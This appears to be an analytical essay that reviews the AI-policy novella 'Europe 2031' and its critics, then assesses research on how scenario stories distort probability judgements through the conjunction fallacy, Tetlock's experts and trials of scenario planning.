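*Europe 2031* came out on 11 June 2026 and runs to about 18,000 words, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The German edition introduces the two main characters as Caroline Dubois, a French trade official at the European Commission, and her German friend Christian Vogt, who runs an AI company in San Francisco. Caroline tries to convince her superiors that AI matters, and Christian comments by text message. The authors say that everything else up to June 2026 really happened. After that they speculate, and invented companies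 replace the real ones. Atlas leads in America, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China.

According to the summary of *Europe 2031*, Europe misjudged how fast AI would move, how much it would change, and its own ability to catch up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a strong, cheap model, and officials in Brussels conclude that catching up won't take much computing power. That August OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints, and Caroline's colleagues decide that AI is a bubble, a few months before coding agents take over software work in San Francisco. Meanwhile the Commission effectively bars its staff from using ChatGPT or Claude on work devices, so the people regulating these systems mostly can't try them.

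The speculative part then goes like this:

| Date | Event | Effect on Europe |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | France and Germany back a rule that critical public services must use only European cloud and AI by 2032 | Agencies start switching to weaker systems |
| June 2027 | Zimo publishes a model that is very good at hacking. After a wave of ransomware, the US and China ban open releases of frontier models | Agencies that bought only European AI suffer most, and Europe depends more on closed American models |
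| May 2028 | Washington makes the Dutch company ASML stop selling older chipmaking machines to China | Europe gives in and gets nothing in return |
| April 2029 | Washington rations frontier AI by country | Most of Europe loses about half its supply |
| 2030 | American companies buy failing European manufacturers and convert them to make robots | Unemployment rises, and investors lose faith in southern European debt |
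| March 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML and threatens to cut Europe off from American AI. China threatens to restrict its exports | Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or refuse both |

The main story breaks off with European leaders still arguing in Washington. In the epilogue, set in June 2034, Caroline lives in New Mexico on money from Christian, and an AI interviews her about what went wrong. Her answers contain most of the authors' advice. The summary condenses it into five recommendations:

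- Build tens of gigawatts of data centres on European soil, partly with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI.
- Form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which also hold important parts of the AI supply chain.
- Adopt Danish-style labour laws, which make dismissals easier but give workers income support and retraining.
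- Develop Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI.
- Give people a positive vision of what AI could do for them. The authors admit that they haven't written one.

In the summary, the blame falls on incentives and institutions rather than individuals. Caroline says the same until the interviewer tells her she doesn't believe it, and then she accuses Europe's leaders of cowardice. The accusation makes a better scene, but incentives and institutions are harder to fix. Caroline wonders whether a leader who did everything right would have lost office to populists who then undid that leader's work.

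*Europe 2031* is a novella that the journalist Tom Chivers wrote from what the project calls a dry scenario. Its FAQ says the aim was to make readers feel AI's impact and not only read about it in the abstract. The FAQ also says that fiction won't be used as a cover against criticism, and that the project tried to make the story consistent, technically sound and traceable to present trends. The novella clearly marks where fact ends and speculation begins, which is worth copying, but even the factual part relies on invented scenes. OpenAI really did release GPT-5, but the colleague who celebrates its failure over a beer is fictional, like Caroline, and much of the case that Brussels didn't understand AI consists of similar scenes.

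### Testing three of the steps

**American computing power.** Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 and 373 GW in 2031. Its count of existing and announced European AI data centres comes to about 2 GW for the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW for 2031. Europe's capacity would therefore grow tenfold, but its share of the world's total would still be only slightly more than 5%, roughly what it is today.

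The estimate of Europe's present share is fairly reliable. Wu, in *Europe's AI infrastructure*, also gives the EU about 5%, and gives the United States close to 75%, compared with 80% in the story. The later figures are less certain. The world total is a reduced version of the *AI 2027* team's forecast, so it isn't independent of that forecast. The American share for 2031, just under 70%, is what remains after subtracting the team's estimates for everyone else. But errors in these figures would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If Europe built twice as much as expected and the world total stayed the same, Europe's share would be 11%.

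The story also depends on Washington using this advantage. In 2029 European customers account for almost a quarter of the use of American frontier AI, and a new rule makes them share a quarter with about 80 other countries. American companies hardly mind, because they have more customers than they can serve. Daan Juijn, one of the authors, told Science|Business that the same shortage would weaken the EU's AI Act, which relies on American companies needing the European market. The argument is coherent, but it holds only if the shortage lasts. The compute forecast includes a detailed estimate of supply but only an assumption that demand will rise rapidly.

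Events supported part of the story within three days of its publication, when the American government made Anthropic block foreigners from its most capable models. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) points out that restrictions by country don't begin until 2029 in the story. Washington was evidently willing to cut off its allies sooner than the authors expected.

The same episode makes their main remedy look weaker. An order to an American developer applies wherever its servers are, so Washington could cut off European users of a data centre in France as easily as users of one in Virginia. In *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Schaefer (2026) reports Juijn's answer that, in the worst case, Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only if they were on European soil. That would be a real threat to companies short of capacity. But it would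 also cut off European businesses that relied on those data centres, so Washington might not believe Europe would do it.

American rationing would hurt Europe much less if Europeans could keep downloading good Chinese open models and running them themselves, but in the story both superpowers ban the release of such models in June 2027. Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, calls this ban a plot device. She argues that China uses open models to spread its technology abroad, so a ban would deprive Beijing of its best competitive tool, and that nobody can recall models people have already downloaded. She also cites a measure by the research group Epoch AI showing that the gap between the frontier and the models behind it shrank from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months.

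The scenario gives both governments a motive. Washington fears that hackers and rivals will use the models, and Beijing wants social stability. A wave of ransomware might well change minds in both capitals. But the scenario provides no evidence that both would act, and no probability that they would, though a great deal depends on whether they do. Without the ban, Europe's choice in 2029 is between rationed American models and slightly older ones that it can run as much as it likes, provided it has the chips.

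In the scenario, the American economy is growing at 3.8% a year by August 2028 and Europe's at 1.6%. Europe still has access to mostly the same models, since rationing starts eight months later. The scenario gives other reasons for the gap: Americans own the companies that profit from AI, and American businesses adopt it faster and reorganise around it in months, while European ones take years. By the scenario's own account, guaranteed access wouldn't have closed the gap, and labour reform and faster adoption would have mattered at least as much as data centres. The compute forecast doesn't help check the growth figures.

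Bertelsmann Stiftung makes a related argument about the large AI data centres that the EU plans to fund. It says the Commission treats a lack of computing power as the main reason Europe hasn't benefited more from AI, whereas demand will decide whether the investment pays off. An official could accept everything *Europe 2031* says about computing power and still not know who would pay to use the data centres.

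### What the remedy would cost

In the alternative future, Europe has 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2031. Kaltheuner calculates that this means 55 GW, which would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if it ran continuously, more than Germany consumed in 2024. The authors expect Europe to have 21 GW anyway, so the recommendation would add about 35 GW, which would need about 300 terawatt-hours a year. This extra capacity would also have to come online very quickly. In the compute forecast, most of it does so in 2030 and 2031, even if Europe had decided to build it in 2026.

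Kaltheuner's more general objection is that there are two ways to be wrong. Europe could ignore a real danger, or it could spend billions and weaken its own rules because of a danger that never comes. *Europe 2031* describes only the first. A reader can put the two together with a simple test. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the scenario is right about the danger, *e* is the share of the damage the remedy would prevent, *L* is the damage and *C* is the cost of the remedy. The story is almost entirely about *L*. If *p* is 40% and *e* is 50%, the damage has to be more than five times the cost. It could easily be that large if the eurozone is at stake, but the authors leave the reader to guess three of the four numbers.

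### Reception and criticism

The timing of the American order brought the scenario a great deal of publicity. *The Guardian* reported that members of the European Parliament had read it, and its authors said it had come up in informal British–German talks, according to money.bg's article on *Europe 2031*. Kaltheuner attended many private meetings about the scenario and thought that, within weeks, elite debate had moved from how Europe could become sovereign to how it could get access to frontier models, no matter what that required. But after nearly every meeting, someone quietly gave her a business card and asked to learn more about the issue.

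Other readers were less impressed. Omni's *Fiktiva scenariot ”Europe 2031” sprids i Bryssel* relays *The Guardian*'s point that several AI projects cited as proof of America's lead had already run into trouble, and quotes Gizmodo's Mike Pearl, who wants the whole trend of such scenarios to die. *A scenario for the harmonised future* parodies Europe 2031 by placing Caroline in a different department and having Europe's existing procedures continue.

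None of this is good evidence that the scenario changed policy. In late November, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That resembles the scenario's message, but the envoy could have reached the same view from the news.

Schaefer spoke to about a dozen people who work on European AI policy and concluded that the cultural divide between Brussels and Silicon Valley is real, with some caveats. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface thought Europeans had been too quick to dismiss competition at the frontier of AI. Other experts in the article objected to the story's portrayal of Brussels or to its remedy. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute thought it unfair to portray Commission officials as out of touch. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said investing public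 money with American companies would give Europe a false sense of security, and preferred to build on Europe's strengths in chipmaking equipment and specialised models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, worried about the safety consequences of copying the American approach.

*Europe 2031* acknowledges that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and says it focuses on sovereignty because Europe can't reduce the risks without some power of its own. Sarah Weiler, a researcher who studies how foreign policy deals with inconclusive evidence, doesn't think safety and sovereignty can be separated so neatly. In her response to the scenario, she argues that a huge building programme could itself speed up AI and give more power to the American companies involved. She worries that the story takes a global race for granted and then recommends competing in it.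 A commenter defended the scenario as a fire alarm that shouldn't be judged as a fire-safety report. Weiler largely agreed that stories have a different purpose, but replied that acting in a badly chosen direction is worse than not acting.

The charge that the scenario serves deregulation is fair for planning and labour law, but much weaker for rules on AI itself. The scenario recommends faster permits, special economic zones and looser rules on dismissal. It also proposes support for displaced workers and strongly backs the EU's code of practice for the largest AI models. Kaltheuner notes that the American government in the story shares the gains from AI through cash payments, while the recommendations to Europe include nothing about taxing AI companies. The group behind the scenario says it took no money from the AI industry, although its members include investors in European AI companies.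 Juijn told Science|Business that he would prefer European-owned data centres running on sustainable power but no longer thought this feasible.

### A plan, and working backwards

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by contrast, is meant to show readers something worth aiming for. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. The scenario assumes good decisions only from the American government. China's cooperation is a forecast, so the AI Futures Project can't defend it by saying that the document is just a recommendation.

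In a comment on the project's announcement, one reader raised the opposite doubt, that American politics was the weak point. The plan depends on political leaders treating AI and relations with China as a single problem by 2028, which the reader considered unlikely. The reader also asked why a government frightened of AI companies wouldn't take them over, since it has the legal powers and voters like simple solutions. The authors can reply that they are describing what should happen, but the plan still has to last through at least three presidential elections. If the government had an 80% chance of keeping to the plan after each election, the plan would have about a 50% chance of surviving all three.

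Another comment under the announcement quotes a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, despite severe limits on AI and robots. The plan shares this wealth with everyone, so a reader who expects much slower growth should also expect the plan to be less popular than it is in the story.

Planners had a method for starting from a wanted future long before this. John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, named it backcasting in 1982. The planner describes the wanted future in detail, asks what must already be in place shortly before it, and continues back to the present. Applied to a pause in AI development, it might go like this:

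1. In 2035, neither superpower is secretly training a more powerful AI.
2. For each to be sure of that, inspectors must be able to monitor the other's data centres by about 2030.
3. The inspectors need equipment that nobody has built yet, so engineers must have working prototypes by 2028.
4. Somebody has to pay for the research now.

If a step needed to start several years ago, the goal can't be met on that timetable. *AI 2040* mostly runs forwards, so that other countries can react to each move, but its crash programme for this kind of equipment came from working backwards. Using both methods is helpful because working backwards uncovers missing preparations and working forwards shows who would try to stop them. The 15% target in *Europe 2031* would benefit from being worked through both ways, starting with where 35 extra gigawatts of power would come from.

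### Mont Fleur

In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 South Africans met several times at Mont Fleur, near Stellenbosch, to write scenarios for the following decade. They included politicians, activists, economists and business people from across the political spectrum. Adam Kahane, a planner from Shell, led the discussions. The group arrived at four futures by asking three questions:

| Question | If the answer is no |
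|---|---|
| Do the negotiations produce a settlement? | Ostrich: the white government refuses to face reality, and conflict continues |
| Is the transition quick and decisive? | Lame Duck: a weak government tries to please everyone, and investors stay away |
| Are the new government's policies sustainable? | Icarus: a popular government spends far too much, and the economy crashes |

If all three answers are yes, the result is Flight of the Flamingos, in which the country develops slowly and everyone rises together. This scenario shows what people could aim for, while the other three are warnings.

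Like *Europe 2031*, Mont Fleur used memorable images to warn readers about the consequences of choices they hadn't yet made. The two differ mainly in who wrote them. Juijn's group also says it combined a broad range of perspectives, since it included researchers, investors and people from think tanks. But co-author Judith Dada recalls in a post about *Europe 2031* that the group soon discovered they saw the world in much the same way. At Mont Fleur, people who might soon be governing or opposing one another had to agree on which futures were possible. Those on the left, for example, had to take Icarus seriously, although it described the failure of a government they might lead.

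Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, two participants from the African National Congress, later ran the finance ministry and the central bank. The new government controlled its spending, and the Icarus scenario didn't happen. Manuel later said that Mont Fleur didn't lead directly to government policy, but that a fair amount of the policy could be traced back to it. Foreign investors and inherited debts also pushed the government towards caution, so nobody can say how much the scenarios contributed.

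A European version could bring together Kaltheuner, Juijn, a trade unionist and an electricity grid operator. They would be unlikely to agree on one story, but they might agree on which questions would lead to different stories depending on the answer, such as whether open models remain available and whether computing power stays scarce.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy with the example of a healthy bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast leads people who believe it to prevent the event. AI scenarios can have either effect. A scenario about a race for superintelligence could persuade governments to agree on limits, or it could persuade each government that the others are racing and that it must speed up.

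Forecasters can sometimes allow for this. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every 10 percentage points in a published forecast scare people into reducing the real chance by 5. If the published forecast is *p*, the real chance becomes

0.6 − 0.5*p*.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 60% chance of a bad outcome, and people react in ways that bring the real chance down to 30%, so the forecast looks far too pessimistic. If publishing 40% would leave the real chance at 40%, that forecast would be right even though people reacted to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a figure that stays correct after publication exists under fairly general conditions. But finding it requires knowing how readers will react, and someone writing a warning would rather publish whichever figure does the most good.

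A successful warning therefore looks wrong afterwards. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is sound. If it is sound, the disaster has a 60% chance of happening without action and a 20% chance with it. If it is unsound, the chance is 5% either way. If the disaster doesn't happen and nobody acted, the reader should now think there is only a 30% chance that the warning was sound. If people did act, that chance is 46%, so the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence against the warning.

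Authors can abuse this by claiming that any failed prediction was a successful warning. They can avoid this suspicion by saying in advance which events the recommended action would prevent and which it wouldn't. For instance, the advice to the EU in *Europe 2031* is unlikely to stop a Chinese company from publishing a powerful hacking model in 2027, or to stop the US and China from banning such releases afterwards. Readers can therefore check those predictions even if Europe follows every recommendation.

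*AI 2027* reached powerful people. The American vice president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The interview is evidence that the scenario got attention, but not that it changed policy. Its effect on other writers is easier to document, since Juijn's group credits *AI 2027* with introducing the format that the group used.

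Markets can react to a scenario faster than governments. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published a scenario set in 2028 in which AI replaces so many office workers that spending falls and the economy suffers. *The Guardian* linked it to a fall in American share prices. The size of the effect is unclear because share prices move for many reasons, but investors who don't believe such a story may still sell if they expect others to.

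## How scenarios change people's judgement

The more detail a writer adds to a story about the future, the less likely the whole story is to come true. For example, "a cyberattack leads the American government to take over an AI company in 2028" can't be more probable than "the American government takes over an AI company in 2028", because the shorter statement is true whenever the longer one is, and also if the government acts for some other reason. Yet people often judge the more detailed statement to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

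### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known experiments on the fallacy. They tested 245 students and then 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the people in Istanbul were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. For each question, one group estimated the chance of an event in 1983, and a separate group estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause.

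| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

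(The figures are geometric means, a kind of average on which a few very high answers have less effect.)

Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, when it should have lowered it. The inconsistency is probably larger than that. If half of all breaks in relations would have happened without an invasion, the second estimate should have been half the first, or 0.07%. The forecasters' answer was nearly seven times that.

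Tversky and Kahneman thought the longer version drew people towards the easier question of whether relations would break down if the Soviet Union did invade Poland. Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of causing a break. The chance of both is only 0.4%, but a reader who is thinking of the 20% will find it hard to give an estimate that low.

The two averages can't both be right, but they don't show which group was wrong. Forecasters who read only about diplomatic relations may have given too low a probability because they didn't think of Poland, in which case the longer version reminded the other group of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating how likely it is.

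Some details have more effect than others. In another experiment, students read about a smuggler, Mr P., and ranked how likely the police were to find out various things about him. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The share was 50% when the statement said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive had the most effect when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to the reader straight away. They suspected that the oil question produced a smaller effect because people who imagine a fall in consumption already think of high prices.

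Good scenario writers look for this kind of detail. Readers who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research will find superintelligence much easier to believe in after reading *AI 2027*. Some of that change is justified, because they have learned of a mechanism. But the story would feel just as convincing if the mechanism were weak.

### Counting futures

The wording of a question can prevent much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. The students estimated how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. The second group can't be larger than the first, but many students said it was:

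| How the students answered | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% |
| As a number out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued from results like these that many supposed biases disappear once people think in frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* covers the dispute. In this experiment the error did not disappear entirely, since one student in nine still made it. These students could also compare the two questions, whereas someone reading a scenario usually sees only the detailed version.

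The method is still useful. A reader can imagine 100 futures that start from today and ask in how many of them AI companies automate their own research by 2030. If the answer is 40, the reader can then ask in how many of those 40 the companies also lose control of their AIs. The second answer can't be more than 40.

### Ten likely steps

Jasmine Sun's objection to *AI 2027* was that the probabilities of the steps in a long story multiply. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

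Authors sometimes reply that the steps in their story aren't independent. This can raise the figure a great deal. Suppose all ten depend on whether AI keeps improving quickly, which has a 50% chance. If it does, each step has a 98% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 62% chance. Every step taken alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is

0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

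If the steps always happened together or not at all, the probability of the whole scenario would be 80%. It could fall below 11% if some steps made others less likely, for example if a frightening accident in one step led governments to stop the race described in the next.

The reply works only if 80% was the chance of each step before anything in the story had happened. In the example, someone who has already accepted the first step should then give the second 84%, and someone who has accepted nine should give the tenth 97%. If a reader accepts everything so far and still gives each new step 80%, that figure already allows for the connections between steps, and the chance of the whole story is still 11%. Stories encourage this second kind of judgement, because readers reach each event having just read about the ones before it.

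Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that a scenario can make a plan's success more convincing than its failure, even if failure is just as probable. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many ways, each too unlikely to be very convincing on its own. A slowdown in AI is hard to portray convincingly for the same reason, since any of several unlikely shocks could cause it.

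### When experts imagined Canada breaking up

If one story can mislead, imagining several may help. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on experts in politics and economics, whose forecasts he had been collecting for almost 20 years and analysed in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, but their forecasts were barely better than assigning a one-third probability to each of three possible outcomes.

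How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than how much they knew. Tetlock used the term "hedgehogs" for those who applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes" for those who drew on many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes made better forecasts and were more willing to change their minds. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

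In the scenario exercises, Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, and about the future of the Japanese economy. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes. They then considered each outcome as a set of more specific paths and gave each path its own probability. For Canada, these paths combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness between the two sides.

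The probabilities the experts first gave for Canada added up to 100%, as they should. Those they gave for the detailed paths added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. In *Mind Wide Open*, economist Bryan Caplan quotes Tetlock's explanation that people find it increasingly hard to keep the other possibilities in mind because the images are vivid and the plots plausible. The experts estimated each path's probability while they were thinking hardest about how it could happen.

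Dividing everything by the total makes the numbers add up to 100% again but doesn't undo the damage. Here is an invented expert who splits the break-up into four paths and leaves the alternative nearly whole:

| | Before | After imagining the paths | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada breaks up | 30% | 80% (four paths at 20% each) | 50% |
| Canada stays together | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 160% | 100% |

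The expert has learned nothing new about Canada but now thinks a break-up is much more likely. Canada stayed together, so the forecast's Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25. Similarly, Tetlock's foxes were no more accurate than hedgehogs after they had adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%.

The foxes did worse because they took unfamiliar possibilities seriously, a habit that normally helped them. Hedgehogs dismissed most of the paths as silly and kept roughly to their original views. Caplan adds that foxes working in their own field were affected most, probably because they knew enough to think of a convincing way for almost anything to happen.

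The finding about probabilities that add up to far more than 100% is stronger than the one about accuracy. Tetlock used only two topics, and the experts raised their estimates for dramatic events that then didn't happen. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have made their forecasts more accurate. But unless surprising events happen as often as people can imagine them, the exercise will make forecasts less accurate on average.

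The way someone divides the future into scenarios can therefore change what people believe about it. Three of the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations involve fast progress in AI. A reader who thought all five equally likely would give fast progress a 60% chance, only because the Centre found a larger number of interesting ways for AI to advance quickly.

### Using one bias against another

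Schoemaker, who taught scenario planning to many managers, knew about the conjunction fallacy and thought planners could use it. Managers are usually overconfident, so when asked for a range that will almost certainly contain next year's market share, they will probably give one that is too narrow. A vivid story about a new competitor makes a low figure seem more likely than it should, so they widen the range. The two errors may partly cancel out.

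In 1993 he tested the idea by asking MBA students to give ranges for quantities they had chosen themselves, such as profit margins, before and after working with scenarios. Their ranges were wider afterwards. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) notes that the 1993 test had no control group. Some of the students might have widened their ranges just because they were asked to think again.

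The two errors also have to be about the same size to cancel out, and Tetlock's results suggest that they often aren't. His hedgehogs, who were the most overconfident, hardly changed their views. The foxes were less overconfident to begin with, and scenarios gave them a new error without correcting an existing one.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 subjects forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next 50 years. Subjects first read one scenario, two scenarios or, in the control group, none. Those who read any scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than the control group. Subjects who read two contradictory scenarios were as confident as those who read one.

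This result can be consistent with Schoemaker's, because Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek also asked directly how confident people felt. They found that the number and type of scenarios did affect the ranges. A person can give a wider range and feel surer of it, as a manager might after a thorough briefing. Confidence also matters, because people who feel sure are less likely to look for more evidence or prepare for being wrong.

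A second scenario can even worsen people's judgement. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts based on an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts, in the direction of the scenario they were using, and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario describes another possible world, so logically it should have made no difference, but a bad future apparently looks worse beside a good one. This is a problem for anyone who adds a hopeful ending to a frightening story to seem less certain, which was one reason *AI 2027* has two endings.

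Studies have found more benefit for decisions than for forecasts. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated that quality themselves. People who have worked through an interesting exercise may well think better of what they decided.

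### Three trials with working planners

All the trials of scenario planning so far used students, who have no experience of the decisions that scenarios are meant to inform. Phadnis and colleagues worked with executives, transport planners and other specialists whom American transport agencies had invited to help them plan. The agencies had to decide which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years, and told the specialists that their views would count.

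The specialists first judged the proposed investments without any scenario. A few days later, the researchers assigned each specialist to one of three or four contrasting futures, choosing at random within each profession. The specialists read about their future, watched a film set in it, discussed what it would mean for transport and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful there. They then judged the investments again. After lunch, they learned about the other futures and how the groups assigned to them had voted, and judged the investments a final time.

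Scenarios did not make the specialists more or less confident overall. At an ocean port, their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it. But 70% of the individual judgements there had changed by the end of the day, with the increases and decreases roughly cancelling out.

After people had worked with a single scenario, they tended to change their judgements of investments in line with it, even though the researchers had asked about the real next 30 years, not the scenario. Of all the judgements that changed, 47% became more favourable and 53% less favourable. The share that became more favourable rose to 63% for investments that were useful in the person's scenario, and the share that became less favourable rose to 69% for those that were wasteful in it.

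One weakness of this evidence is that each group's own votes determined which investments counted as useful in its scenario. To some extent, the trial shows people repeating judgements they had made an hour earlier. An independent panel could have rated the investments instead. Phadnis and colleagues also had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so nobody knows how many opinions would have changed after a day of discussion without scenarios.

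Specialists were less likely to change judgements they already felt certain about. At the port, they changed 37% of those and 76% of the rest. Phadnis and colleagues note that this could partly be an artefact, since someone who is already completely in favour can't become more so. But it resembles what happened to Tetlock's hedgehogs, and it counts against the idea that scenarios cure overconfidence.

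The third trial, at a federal agency, tested whether seeing several futures makes people prefer plans that they can change later. For each type of infrastructure, 27 specialists chose among four strategies, ranging from committing to specific projects now to setting money aside and choosing later. They chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards, while support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. This is probably the best result for scenario sets in any of the experiments, because such sets are supposed to encourage people to keep their options open. However, the questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, so some specialists may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for.

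### Forty-five minutes of training

Unlike these trials, the Good Judgment Project checked people's predictions against events. The project was a research team, including Tetlock, that competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

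Both courses took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to come up with more possible futures and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, and not to give a set of alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts had done. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.

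The Brier scores below are for questions that stayed open for at least a month in the first year. The tournament used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, so always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
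| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In a team, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In a team, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In a team, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Across all the questions, people given scenario training did better than those given no training, but worse than those given probability training. Scenario training helped most in the first week and made no difference in the middle two weeks. Perhaps a list of possible futures is most useful when people know little about a question, while past frequencies remain useful for longer. By the last week, working in a team made more difference than either kind of training.

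The gap between the two courses is small and may not be reliable. When the team later looked only at people who forecast individually and had answered more than 30 questions, the courses did equally well, improving scores by 10% and 11%. By then, the project had already dropped separate scenario training and merged some of it into the probability course. Wicke (2019), in *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis*, cites the project's research as evidence that training in how to generate scenarios has some benefit. That is fair, but the people who benefited had built their own scenarios, given them probabilities and been told about the usual mistakes, none of which is true of someone who just reads a finished story.

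### What executives and reviewers think

Companies adopted scenario planning long before anyone had tested it. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. When Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature more than 30 years later, they found only the three student experiments and a field study. In the field study, companies that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but the study couldn't rule out that successful companies have more time and money for planning.

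In a 2013 survey, 40% of executives said scenario planning had little effectiveness, according to McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning*. McKinsey mostly blames inexperience and managers who leave the work to junior staff. It describes a manufacturer whose planners repeatedly presented their scenarios to senior executives without result. The executives acted only after debating the scenarios and writing their own stories looking back from the future. This fits Wack's experience at Shell, where a good document changed little by itself. But McKinsey sells strategy advice, so it has an interest in concluding that the method works if companies do it properly. The survey can't show whether that is true, because it measured opinions rather than results.

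Reviewers disagree about whether scenarios reduce bias. Nielsen, in *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, lists remedying cognitive biases among the benefits that earlier writers have claimed. *Scenario thinking* challenges the claim that scenarios overcome biases and lead to better strategic decisions. On overconfidence, the experiments give more support to *Scenario thinking*.

The way planners ask for extreme outcomes may be part of the problem. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) asked some people for "probable" extreme values of various driving forces, some for "plausible" ones and others for "surprising" ones. The plausible values were much the same as the probable ones, but the surprising values were different. A planner who asks experts for plausible extremes, as the Government Office for Science did in 2023, may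 therefore learn little more than what they think is likely, and could just as easily ask what would surprise them.

### Reading a single story about AI

None of these experiments used a scenario about AI, so applying their results to readers of *AI 2027* or *Europe 2031* is an inference. The effect could be weaker for readers who know the subject well, although Tetlock's results with specialists are a reason to doubt this.

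The most likely effect of a single vivid story is that readers give its ending too high a probability, or at least a higher one than they would give the same ending in a plain sentence. Kokotajlo's main argument for writing scenarios is that doing so may show that an outcome needs only ordinary steps. That is a good reason to stop calling the outcome impossible, but it is much less help in judging whether the chance is 5% or 50%. The experiments suggest that readers will overestimate how much they have learned about that probability.

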